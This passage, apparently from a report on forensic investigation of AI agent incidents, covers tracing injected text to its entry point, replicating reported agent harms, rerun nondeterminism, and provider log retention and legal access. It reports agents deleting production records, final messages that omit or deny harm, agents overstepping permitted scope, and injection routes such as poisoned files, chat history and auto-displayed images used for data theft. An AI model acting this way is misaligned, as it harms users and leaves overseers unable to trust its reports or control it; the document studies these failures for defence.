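In the researchers' example, an agent opens a bill with the account number UK12345678901234567890, then sends money to that account and cites "in-3". The log shows that the number was in the bill before the payment, but not that "in-3" is the bill. In a second version of the evidence, the researchers added only a table of labels, with a row linking "in-3" to the bill's place in the log. Sonnet correctly named the bill with both versions, but its answer without the table was a guess.

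The relation is simple to write down. Let $H$ be the set of earlier records that contain the value, $B$ the labels that the agent cited, and $m$ the table that turns a label into a record. The cited records that contain the value are

$$J = H \cap \{m(b) : b \in B\}$$

In 36 of the 64 cases, a reader could answer without the table $m$, because the agent had cited nothing or no earlier record contained the value. A reader needed the table for the other 28. In four of those, earlier records contained the value but the agent had cited none of them, so a reader who guessed that it had cited one would be wrong.

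To avoid rewarding guesses, the researchers scored each answer for grounded correctness:

$$G = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \equiv v \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $y$ is the reader's answer and $v$ is the answer that the evidence in front of the reader justifies. If the evidence is insufficient, "cannot tell" scores 1 and a lucky guess scores 0. The results for the 28 cases were:

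| Reader | Label table | Supported findings | Justified "cannot tell" | Unsupported claims | Unsupported but right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | No | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Luna | No | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Yes | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Sonnet's guesses were right 85% of the time, which is good enough for deciding where to look next. They can't support a finding, though, because an investigator with the same evidence couldn't tell which four were wrong. Adding another AI reader wouldn't solve this. In 11 cases, both readers made the same unsupported claim and happened to be right, so their agreement would have looked like confirmation. Sonnet again made 26 unsupported claims when random codes replaced the labels.

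Across all 64 cases, the table raised Sonnet's grounded answers from 26 to 49 and Luna's from 38 to 49. The number of answers that matched the full record rose much less, from 46 to 49 for Sonnet and from 43 to 49 for Luna. The table therefore mainly supplied evidence for answers that had previously been correct guesses.

Even with the table, both readers got 15 of the 64 cases wrong. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels made no errors in either condition. An investigator should use the program for a question this mechanical.

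The researchers removed the table from complete records, so their results don't show how often real logs lack one. A missing table may be impossible to rebuild, because labels such as "in-3" apply to a single session and could mean something else in the next. Even with the table, a citation shows only which source the agent named, and a different source may have influenced the agent.

### The point of entry

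If malicious text reached an agent, an investigator will want to know how. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) starts with an example involving GPT-Researcher, an open-source program that writes reports from web pages and the user's own files. A user complains that one report contains false information. The program's log lists the question, the research plan, the addresses of the web pages and the requests to the model. From this, an analyst rules out the web pages and an error by the model, and concludes that someone has tampered with the user's files. Ruling out the web pages would be risky in a real case, because the log doesn't include their contents, which might have changed.

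The log helps little from here because it describes whole actions, such as planning research or opening a page. The program carries out each action through many function calls, which are instructions to run particular pieces of code. The analyst needs to find the compromise entry point, which is Cai and colleagues' term for the function call that first brought the malicious text into the program.

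GPT-Researcher's source code contained 1,895 calls that could have brought in untrusted data, and the analyst could rule out only 377 of them from the log. The call that did was in the line `ret_data = loader.load()`, which doesn't mention the user's files. To find out what it did, the analyst had to trace `loader` back to a list of tools for opening PDFs, text files and web documents. Repeating this for the remaining 1,518 calls would take hours.

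Cai and colleagues built a tool called Origin to shorten the search:

1. Origin traces data through the source code, from the result of every such call to every variable the data could reach.
2. The program's developers label the functions that use external sources, such as websites, or internal ones, such as stored files and memory. In the test programs, only 2–9% of functions needed a label.
3. Origin uses these labels to sort functions into groups. The groups cover receiving requests, planning and acting, recalling stored material, and assembling prompts.
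4. The analyst asks about whole groups, for example whether stored material can flow into a prompt and from there into an action. Origin returns only the functions on such a path.
5. The analyst picks a start and an end point from this smaller set, and Origin lists the possible routes between them.

The researchers tested Origin on eight attacks against five open-source programs. Each time, the analyst narrowed the candidates to one, which was the correct entry point. The questions about groups left only 6% to 36% of the variables to inspect. Three existing code-analysis tools traced the route in only one of 24 attempts, even though the researchers had given them its start and end points.

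One attack on Quivr, a chat assistant, spanned two conversations. The attacker's message entered the saved chat history in the first conversation, and the assistant retrieved it in the second while talking to the victim. The analyst traced each conversation separately, then connected them through the database table that both had used. An analyst would need the same approach to trace a false account number that stayed in the joinery agent's memory from August to October.

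Eight out of eight is encouraging, but the test was small and the analyst's judgement contributed to the result. Origin put many functions in the wrong group, with a precision of only 70% for the coding assistant aider. An entry point is also only a place in the code. If the program didn't log which file it was opening, the analyst would know which line opened the malicious file, but not which of several hundred files it was. The finding would then mainly help the developers decide what to log in future.

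Origin's biggest limitation is that it is meant for programs whose code fixes the order of the steps. Cai and colleagues exclude assistants such as OpenClaw, in which the model chooses the next tool. One of the test programs, SWE-agent, lets its model choose tools in a loop, but in that attack the malicious text entered before the loop and took effect after it. For an agent like the joinery firm's, an investigator would do better to search the saved tool results for the earliest one containing the malicious text, though this works only if the full results were saved.

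### Replication as a test of cause

Incident reports usually give a cause, such as a careless model or a badly placed password. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) test such claims by experiment in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. Their system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds a reported incident offline in two versions meant to differ only in the claimed cause, then runs AI agents on both.

Reports of the Replit deletion blame the fact that development and the live site used the same database. The researchers built a small software project in which running the tests recreates a table in the production database. An agent that fixes a bug and runs the tests to check its work therefore wipes 1,206 records. In the matched control, the tests use a temporary database. For a given model, the effect of the shared database is

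$$\tau = \Pr(\text{harm} \mid \text{hazard present}) - \Pr(\text{harm} \mid \text{hazard absent})$$

The researchers control whether the hazard is present, so a difference in outcomes between the two versions is evidence that the hazard causes harm. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

AI agents did most of the building, so the researchers added several checks. A scripted reckless agent had to cause harm in the incident version but not in the control. A model from a different company reviewed each build. Ordinary code checked the final state of the files, databases or accounts to determine whether harm had occurred, regardless of what the agent said.

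Wang and colleagues compared 253 reports with the most detailed sources they could find. They corrected 76 and found two that the sources contradicted. One headline said that an AI agent had deleted a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. The researchers used the reports that qualified to build 108 replications of 96 incidents, at an average cost of $3.28 each.

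They ran five current models three times in each version. The models caused harm in 18–33% of the incident sessions and in at most 1% of the controls. The individual replications came out as follows:

| Result | Replications | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 32 | Significantly more harm with the blamed cause than without it |
| Suggestive | 23 | Some harm with the blamed cause, but too little for a significant difference |
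| Not reproduced | 51 | No harm with the blamed cause |
| No control | 2 | Some harm, but no control session to compare it with |

About 30% of the replications supported the reported cause. The paper's summary gives 89%, but this is the share in which any model ever caused the reported harm. It includes 39 of the 51 failures, where the researchers later reproduced the harm by using older or weaker models, giving the agents more turns or correcting details of the build. They made the same corrections to the controls, which is fair, but they kept trying until a model caused harm or they ran out of permitted changes. The 89% is therefore evidence that most of the reported harms are possible, but weak evidence of how likely they are.

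In five of the 32 supported results, the control differed from the incident version in more than the blamed cause. When another AI model rebuilt 11 incidents from the same records, the two rebuilds matched on whether the incident recurred in only six cases. Each had few sessions, so chance may explain some of the mismatches, but the result probably also depends on how the builder fills the gaps in a report. Repeat runs were more consistent. The researchers ran 15 of the replications 30 more times with GPT-5.6 Luna, and each one that had caused harm before did so again.

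A supported replication shows that the blamed condition can make agents built on the tested models cause the harm, but not that it did so in the original incident, which may have involved a different model, different instructions or an unreported second cause. The researchers also ran the Replit replication in two finished products, Codex and Claude Code. Neither deleted anything in three sessions, because the models asked for permission during the code freeze. The surrounding software and instructions can evidently matter as much as the shared database.

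A failed replication is even harder to interpret, because reports seldom give the model's version, the system prompt, the earlier conversation or the tool output just before the harmful step. Of the 51 replications that failed at first, 11 needed a product detail that the report had left out. In some cases the missing detail was that the product automatically displays images in the agent's replies, which an attacker can exploit to extract data.

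Wang and colleagues also recreated the beginning of the Hugging Face incident with 70 agents running Claude Haiku 4.5. Half could not finish their task because another agent had their decryption key. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of these 35 agents asked for their key there. When the same line listed a read-only mirror instead, no agent posted. This is good evidence that stuck agents will use a shared channel that nobody assigned to them. But the replication gave its agents a message board, while OpenAI's agents had to make their own out of a package server.

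A full transcript lets researchers test a cause much more precisely. Wang and colleagues took 208 sessions in which an agent had caused harm and cut each one just before the first harmful step. They changed one thing the model had seen, such as removing the user's request for that step, and had the same model choose again five times. As a control, they added a neutral note of the same length to check whether any extra text would change the choice. In 118 sessions, at least one edit reduced the harm by half or more. The most common explanations were that the task included a request for the harmful step (63 sessions) and that the agent had never seen the hazard (53). In another 42 sessions, the model usually took the step even with a warning in plain view.

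An investigator could do the same with the transcript of a real incident, provided the same model was still available.

### Why rerunning differs from replaying

Replaying a Google Docs editing log rebuilds the document exactly, because each entry is a finished change. Software can similarly replay an agent's transcript by returning each saved output in order, without calling the model. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) did this for six small incidents and got identical results 20 times in a row. The test was easy because the original runs used a simple program instead of a model.

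This kind of replay can test a fix. In one of the six incidents, a trading agent is asked to sell about $1,000 of stock but sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Chawla and Koul sent the saved order to a new version of the trading tool with a spending cap, and the tool blocked it. This shows that the cap would have stopped the order, but not why the agent placed it. To find out what the agent would have done with a different request, an investigator has to run the model again, and the model may act differently even if the request is the same.

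Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, express a model's output as a function of everything it depends on:

$$y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)$$

Here $x$ is the input and $s$ is the seed, a number that determines the software's random choices. $M$ is the model, $D$ is the hardware and software it runs on, and $T$ is a set of numerical settings. $B$ is the state of the batch, the group of requests the server is processing together.

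The seed matters because a model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. One different token can lead to a different tool call, which may change everything after it. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always pick the most probable token, which should remove the randomness, but the outputs of hosted models still vary.

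Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the remaining variation to $B$. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. The batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers, and it depends on how busy the server is. Other customers' traffic can therefore slightly change the probabilities, and sometimes the most probable token. Xin and colleagues changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems.

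People who run their own models can now prevent this without slowing them much. *LLM-42* (2026) reported in January that a single request for repeatable output could cut a server's total output by 56%. By November, Xin and colleagues could get exactly repeatable outputs from two open-weight models at 1.04–1.17 times the normal delay per token. If the joinery firm ran such a model itself, it could make its agent's decisions repeatable in this way.

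The customer of a hosted model has much less control. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) points out that providers also update models silently and replace the low-level code that runs them. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) describes calls to six hosted services in September, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. It lists the default sampling settings as unknown because the providers don't disclose them. Choosing the settings explicitly doesn't always help. DeepSeek's documentation says that its reasoning model ignores the temperature. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that the amount of reasoning differed by about 13% between two identical requests to that model with the temperature at zero.

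A provider can also withdraw a model altogether, as OpenAI did with the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

### How much agents vary between runs

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, using simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same call. On a scale where 1 means identical, the runs scored 0.87 for the order of the tools and 0.69 for the arguments. When two runs diverged, they did so in the first two steps 60% of the time. The models are now old, and the temperature was 1, so current agents with other settings may be more consistent. Many of the differences were harmless, such as a search worded differently.

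But some differences in arguments are serious. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) repeated identical runs of AI agents that place medical orders. With sampling on, an agent using a Llama model submitted different values in 28 of the 43 groups of runs that placed orders. The medication differed in five groups and the dose in three. An investigator who reran the joinery payment once and saw the correct account number therefore could not conclude that the original log was wrong.

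Rerunning only part of a session reduces the variation. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, studied 536 failures by teams of AI agents working on web tasks, all at temperature zero. The same failure occurred 68% of the time when they restarted the whole task, and 81% of the time when they replayed the saved steps up to the failure and ran the model live from there. The gap was about 10 percentage points when they could replay only two or three steps, and 26 points when they could replay nine or more.

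Some of the remaining variation came from outside the model. In one original run, Wikipedia's server returned the data the agent had requested, but during the replay it returned a "too many requests" error. If an agent behaves differently after such an error, an investigator without the original response might mistakenly blame the model.

Luan and colleagues also reran 54 originally successful tasks three times each without changes, and more than half of these attempts failed. So if an investigator removes a suspicious email, reruns the agent once and gets a different result, the email may not have caused the difference. Wang and colleagues' design addresses this by running both versions repeatedly and comparing how often the result occurs in each.

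### What to save for a useful rerun

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists the layers at which two runs of an agent can diverge and what someone would have to hold fixed at each. The table combines their list with the records that the other studies needed.

| What can differ | What to save |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version that produced each reply, and a way to run it later |
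| Sampling | Temperature, related settings and the seed, if there is one |
| Server | Hardware, software version and numerical settings |
| Input | Everything the model received, including hidden instructions, earlier messages, memory, retrieved documents and tool descriptions |
| Tool use | Every call, argument, result and error, in the order they occurred |
| The agent's own code | Its version, including the rules for retries, time limits and approvals |
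| Outside data | Copies of the files, web pages and database rows as they were, and the time |
| Citations | The table that links each label to a record |

A deployer can save most of this itself. The exceptions for a hosted model are the server's details and continued access to the model. If the model is still available but the server's details are not, an investigator can partly compensate by running each version many times. The investigator cannot compensate for a missing input, because the rerun would test a different situation.

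Recording the steps takes little time or space. Chawla and Koul's tool added about 23 microseconds per step and stored at most 1.44 KB, although real sessions with long documents would need far more storage. Privacy is a harder problem, because a full recording can contain passwords and personal data. The tool removes secrets before saving anything, but if it treated bank details as secret, an investigator of the joinery payment would lose the account number in dispute. It could instead replace each account number with a consistent code and keep the key separately, which is another use of evidence binding.

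### Reasoning traces as evidence of cause

Hydari and Iqbal explain that each token a model generates becomes part of the input for the next. The reasoning a model generates before it acts can therefore influence the action. It can also reveal what other records can't, such as that the Hugging Face agents recognized their attack was outside the permitted scope. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that when an event such as a support ticket starts an agent automatically, the only record of its reasoning is whatever the surrounding software captures.

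However, the action also depends directly on the rest of the input. Even if the joinery agent's trace mentions the invoice, the agent might have paid the same account had the trace said something else. The agent's text can also omit important information. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol examine 164 harmful sessions by two other models. In all 164, the agent acted without first identifying the hazard in its own text, although in 64 it had already received a tool result that showed the hazard. An investigator who read only the agent's text from those 64 sessions might wrongly conclude that the agent had never received the information.

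Agents' accounts after the fact can be even less reliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6 Luna's did so in 18 of 49. For this reason, Wang and colleagues didn't count an agent's account of its actions as evidence of cause. That rule seems too strict for an investigator, who can use a statement in the agent's reasoning to decide what to test.

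Suppose the joinery agent's reasoning includes "the invoice gives the account ending in 4471", and the old email contains the same number. The investigator could restore the saved input from just before the payment and run the model 20 times with the number changed in the email, 20 times with it changed in the invoice, and 20 times with neither changed. If changing the invoice nearly always changes the payment and changing the email almost never does, the stated reason is probably right. If changing the email is what changes the payment, the stated reason was misleading. Either result would show what the model tends to do with that input, but the original run could still have been an exception.

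The investigator might also want to delete the sentence about the invoice from the reasoning and see whether the payment changes. With one of Anthropic's hosted models, the investigator would need Anthropic's help, because the firm's own copy of the reasoning is encrypted.

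## How long providers keep records, and who can obtain them

An investigator can't get a record that the provider has already deleted. Much of what the public knows about how providers delete conversations, and how a court can stop them, comes from a copyright suit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023. Other news organisations later joined. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their articles.

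### The 2025 preservation order

The court first heard in January 2025 that OpenAI was deleting some of these logs. Ona T. Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, refused to make the company save everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had deleted. By May, OpenAI still had not told the court whether it would do so without an order. On 13 May, Wang directed it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it (*Order*, 2025). OpenAI soon asked for a narrower order. Wang declined because it was too early to weigh the burden against the need, according to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025), in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

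OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) reports that the order to preserve data covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, along with most businesses that used the models through the API. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu. It also did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had none of their prompts or answers to preserve. OpenAI put the saved data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access.

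OpenAI's duty to save new data ended on 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required it to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. OpenAI also agreed to keep saving logs from accounts linked to 89 web domains, most of which appear to be news sites.

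OpenAI says the remaining data dates from April to September 2025, although the order came in May. This is probably because OpenAI takes up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat, so some chats that users deleted in April were still on its systems when the order arrived.

Suppose the joinery firm is in Britain, its agent used OpenAI's API, and the mistaken payment happened in June 2025. The order would have stopped OpenAI from deleting its record of the session in July, but the October agreement would have ended the duty to keep it. The court was preserving evidence for a copyright case, so it had no reason to consider what the joinery firm might need.

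### The sample of 20 million conversations

OpenAI keeps tens of billions of ChatGPT logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). In a brief filed in November 2025, OpenAI (2025) explained that it could not simply search them for mentions of The New York Times. It compresses conversations before moving them to long-term offline storage, where only a few details, such as the date, are searchable. To find every mention, it would have to decompress billions of conversations.

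The two sides therefore negotiated a sample. The news organisations first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and eventually accepted the 20 million that OpenAI had offered. They picked the conversations from a list of metadata, and OpenAI began decompressing them and removing identifying details.

OpenAI and the news organisations then disagreed about what OpenAI should hand over. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and produce only the relevant conversations. The news organisations wanted the whole sample, although they had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations would be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million. Having the whole sample would let them choose their own search terms instead of relying on OpenAI's.

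Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes Stein's finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs.

A sample like this can show how often something happens, but it would be almost useless for investigating one incident. If OpenAI holds at least 20 billion conversations, a random sample of 20 million would have at most a one in 1,000 chance of including any particular conversation. Removing the identifying details would also remove the evidence of who used the system.

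An investigator would do better to ask for specific records. OpenAI was able to search for accounts linked to the 89 domains, and Ezell and colleagues note that it can use a conversation ID, which users can include when they report a problem, to find that conversation's log. The joinery firm should therefore give the provider its account name, the time of the payment and any request or session IDs in its own log. A request for "all conversations mentioning Denby Timber" would be much harder to answer.

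The news organisations now dispute OpenAI's account of how hard its logs are to search. In July 2026 they asked the court to penalise the company for withholding evidence. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports their allegation that an OpenAI employee's testimony contradicted the company's earlier claims. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they also accuse OpenAI of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content.

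These are allegations from the other side in a lawsuit. As of 2 November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright claims, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Even so, an investigator who is told that a search is impossible should ask someone who runs the storage system for a technical explanation.

### Published storage periods

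The table gives the retention periods that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published by late 2025. Companies change these periods, so an investigator needs the ones that applied on the day of the incident.

| Record | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat that the user keeps | In the account until the user deletes it | In the account until the user deletes it; data for training, up to five years | 18 months by default; the user can change this |
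| Consumer chat that the user deletes | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | About two months under its general deletion policy |
| Business use through the API | 30 days in its logs | 30 days | 55 days for the Gemini API |
| Flagged or reviewed content | Longer if security or the law requires | Up to two years for detected violations | Up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen |
| Zero data retention | Never logs inputs or outputs | Does not store them by default, but the law may require it | Available to some cloud customers, who must also turn off temporary caching |

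Business chat products have their own retention rules. With ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, for example, the customer's administrators decide how long to keep conversations, and OpenAI removes deleted ones within 30 days.

Suppose the joinery firm's agent made the payment on 1 October and the firm noticed on 15 November, 45 days later. If the agent used OpenAI's or Anthropic's API under the standard terms, the provider's copy would have expired around 31 October. With the Gemini API, it would last until about 25 November, so the firm would have about ten days to ask Google to preserve it. With zero data retention, the provider would have had no copy to preserve, even on the day of the payment.

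Suppose the clerk had instead used a consumer chatbot and kept the chat. Any of the three providers would still have it on 15 November. If the clerk had deleted it straight after the payment, OpenAI and Anthropic should have erased it by the end of October, while Google might still have a copy. If the clerk had waited until 21 October to delete it, OpenAI or Anthropic could have kept it until 20 November, because they have up to 30 days from the deletion to erase it.

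The longer retention period for flagged content might not help investigate accidents. A provider's safety system could flag a request for help forging an invoice, but it probably wouldn't flag an agent misreading a genuine one. Under these rules, providers therefore tend to keep evidence of misuse longer than evidence of accidents.

Under zero data retention, the provider can't supply the prompts or the answers, though it may still have billing records that show when a business used a model and how much. An investigator has to get the rest from others who hold records. A business that wants zero data retention for privacy should therefore decide beforehand what to record itself. For example, it might keep full prompts on its own servers for six months and let only two employees open them.

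### Routes to the records

An investigator who is in time still needs the right to see the record. The main routes are:

| Route | Who can use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| User export | The account holder, or an investigator with consent or legal authority | Contains only what the service includes in exports |
| Business audit interface | The customer's administrators | Covers only that customer's accounts, and some products may be missing |
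| Warrant | Police, with a judge's approval | Can reach only what the provider still has |
| Subpoena | Prosecutors, regulators and parties to a lawsuit | May not be enough to get the content of conversations |
| Civil discovery | Parties to a lawsuit | Slow, and the request must be relevant and proportionate |
| Voluntary disclosure | Anyone the provider chooses to help | The provider selects the records |

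The joinery firm would probably start with the audit interface, if its contract includes one, because using it doesn't require going to court. Someone defrauded by the firm's agent could not use the interface and would have to ask the firm for the records, persuade the police to act, or sue.

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 affects who can obtain records and how. The government generally needs a warrant to get the content of stored communications from providers the Act covers, but it can use a subpoena to get basic account details, such as the customer's name and payment method. The Act generally bars those providers from giving content to private litigants, even under a subpoena. Congress wrote the Act for email and similar services, and it is not fully settled how it applies to chatbot conversations.

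The Act also lets investigators require a covered provider to preserve the records it already has for 90 days while they seek a warrant, and they can renew this for another 90. In the Gemini example, the police could do this during the ten days that remained before deletion. With a standard OpenAI or Anthropic API account, a request on day 45 would achieve nothing because the records would no longer exist.

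One of the first publicly known warrants for ChatGPT records came from a child abuse case in Maine. Forbes reported in October 2025 that a suspected administrator of child abuse websites had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and replies. The prompts were harmless, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a *Star Trek* character. Homeland Security investigators used the prompts to ask OpenAI for the account's details and its other conversations, and OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet of data.

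The investigators wanted these records mainly to establish who used the account. They had already identified a suspect from other things the person told the agent, so OpenAI's data could support the identification without being its only basis.

### California's subpoena to OpenAI

The storage periods for customers' chats don't apply to OpenAI's own research records, which investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion were asking for. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August. California followed on 30 September, and *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes an investigation into incidents resulting from the operations of the company and its models.

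California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state wanted details of every incident that the company knew about. In its complaint, quoted in Johnson (2026), *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, the state alleges that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public material, such as the company's own blog posts, and a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI had redacted these messages, which described some of the incidents only in general terms.

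If the allegation is accurate, the state still had much less evidence than the METR and Redwood reviewers, who read about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI's invitation. A company that cooperates voluntarily can provide more records, and sooner, than one that contests a legal demand. But a cooperating company can decide what the review covers, whereas a state can ask a court to enforce a demand that the company has answered too narrowly.

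The investigation did produce a count of incidents. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both numbers are based on the same definition of an incident, someone relying on public reports would have known about at most a third of them. A list of the incidents with dates and descriptions would show whether the definitions match.

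The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also raises the question of when OpenAI knew about the attack. It alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. But in the timeline from OpenAI's Black Hat talk, OpenAI staff contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials before Hugging Face confirmed the link.

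Both descriptions could be partly right, because OpenAI might have known about a problem in its test before it knew about the attack. Staff messages and security alerts from 17 to 20 July would be the best evidence of when it learned of each. A subpoena can cover such messages, but agent transcripts would contain only what the agents did.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires some companies to make and keep logs before anything goes wrong. These duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used for hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. An agent that pays a joinery firm's suppliers would probably not count as high-risk.

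The Act also uses *provider* in a different sense. Suppose a software company builds a tool for screening job applicants on one of Anthropic's models and sells it to an employer. Under the Act, the software company is the provider of the high-risk system and the employer is its deployer. Anthropic is the provider of a general-purpose model, which has separate rules. The main duties concerning logs and incidents are:

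| Article | Whom it binds | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The software company | Build the system so that it can automatically log events throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The software company | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The employer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and report a serious incident to the software company and then to the authorities |
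| 73 | The software company | Report a serious incident to the authorities and investigate it |

Other laws, particularly data protection laws, can change the six-month minimum. Neither article requires Anthropic to keep its own copy of the conversations for six months, so Anthropic could still delete that copy after 30 days.

Article 73 normally gives the company up to 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The company may send an incomplete report first. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. This rule could help an investigator who wants to rerun the incident on the same version.

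The time limit for reporting starts when the company becomes aware of the incident, not when the incident happens. If the employer discovered a serious incident 45 days after it happened and informed the software company at once, a report on day 60 could still be on time. A provider that keeps records for 30 days would have deleted its copy a month before that report. The investigation would then depend mainly on what the six-month logs contain.

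Article 12 gives little detail about what the logs must contain. It requires logging that helps companies identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. It lists required fields only for certain remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system checked, what input led to a match and who verified the result.

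For that kind of system, the log would help an investigator establish who checked a result and what the system had received. Article 12 does not explicitly require the hiring tool's log to include the full prompts, the retrieved documents, the exact model version or any reasoning. A log of times and error codes might contain too little to answer most of the five questions, and the Act does not make clear whether such a log would comply. The log would also rarely show effects outside the system, such as whether a rejected applicant lost a job, and an investigator would need the employer's other records for that evidence.

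The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the logging duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission did not propose the same delay for Article 73, but that article has little practical effect until the rules defining a high-risk system apply. A company that built such a tool in 2026 therefore shouldn't assume that its customers were already keeping six months of logs.

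The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues quote a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, under which developers would report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and analyse its root cause. A developer with poor logs could submit a poor reconstruction and still comply with that wording.

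### The argument over longer storage

Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when an incident needs more investigation. They recommend a policy similar to Anthropic's, which keeps most data for 30 days but can keep records of detected violations for up to two years. Each log entry would include the time, anonymised user and session identifiers, and the model or component that produced it.

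An extension works only if someone notices the incident before the default period ends. The joinery firm noticed after 45 days, which would have been too late to request an extension under a 30-day default but would have left another 45 days to do so under a 90-day default. The length of the default period is therefore the most important part of the proposal, but Ezell and colleagues don't recommend a specific number of days.

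Their other suggestion would help the firm more. Developers and deployers could keep logs for longer when an incident is more likely or could do more harm, even if nobody has reported one. Their examples include agents that assist with financial decisions, make purchases through users' accounts or view information about weapons. An agent that pays invoices fits this description well.

*Reconstructing AI Incidents from Provider Records: Lessons from Cloud Forensics* accepts that a full investigation may be impossible under zero data retention, but suggests that strict eligibility rules could reduce some incidents, such as misuse. This is less convincing for accidents, because a carefully vetted customer's agent can still copy the wrong account number.

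The case against longer storage is strongest for personal conversations. In its brief, OpenAI pointed out that people use ChatGPT to draft intimate letters, ask about their immigration status and manage their money. OpenAI also noted that the Times had claimed reporters' privilege over some of its own AI logs. Removing users' names does not always protect them, because a conversation may describe a job, a town and an illness that together identify someone. People may also be less candid with a chatbot if they expect strangers to read what they wrote. A breach of a larger archive can also expose more conversations.

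People may also request data that was saved for a different purpose. After Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the 20 million conversations to the news organisations, other plaintiffs in the related copyright cases demanded to inspect them too. Divorce lawyers, employers and police investigating something else could similarly request conversations that a provider kept for incident investigators.

OpenAI is an imperfect advocate for this view because it chose to keep tens of billions of conversations. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues that a company that really cared about privacy "wouldn't be collecting all this data to begin with". OpenAI keeps chats partly because users like to return to them, but that can't justify keeping chats that users have deleted.

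The two sides are arguing partly about different records. Most of the privacy objection concerns what people tell a chatbot, while an investigator of the joinery payment mainly needs records of what the agent read and did. A provider could keep an agent's tool calls, their results, the model version and the session identifiers for six months, and still erase ordinary deleted chats after 30 days. It could also restrict access to the records it keeps longer, as OpenAI did with the data it saved under the court's order.

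The division is imperfect, because an agent that searches someone's inbox may retrieve emails as private as anything in a chat. The provider could store only a cryptographic hash of each retrieved document and leave the deployer to keep the text. If the joinery firm later produced an invoice, an investigator could use the hash to check whether it was exactly what the model had received. The firm would still have to keep the invoice, since nobody can rebuild a document from its hash.
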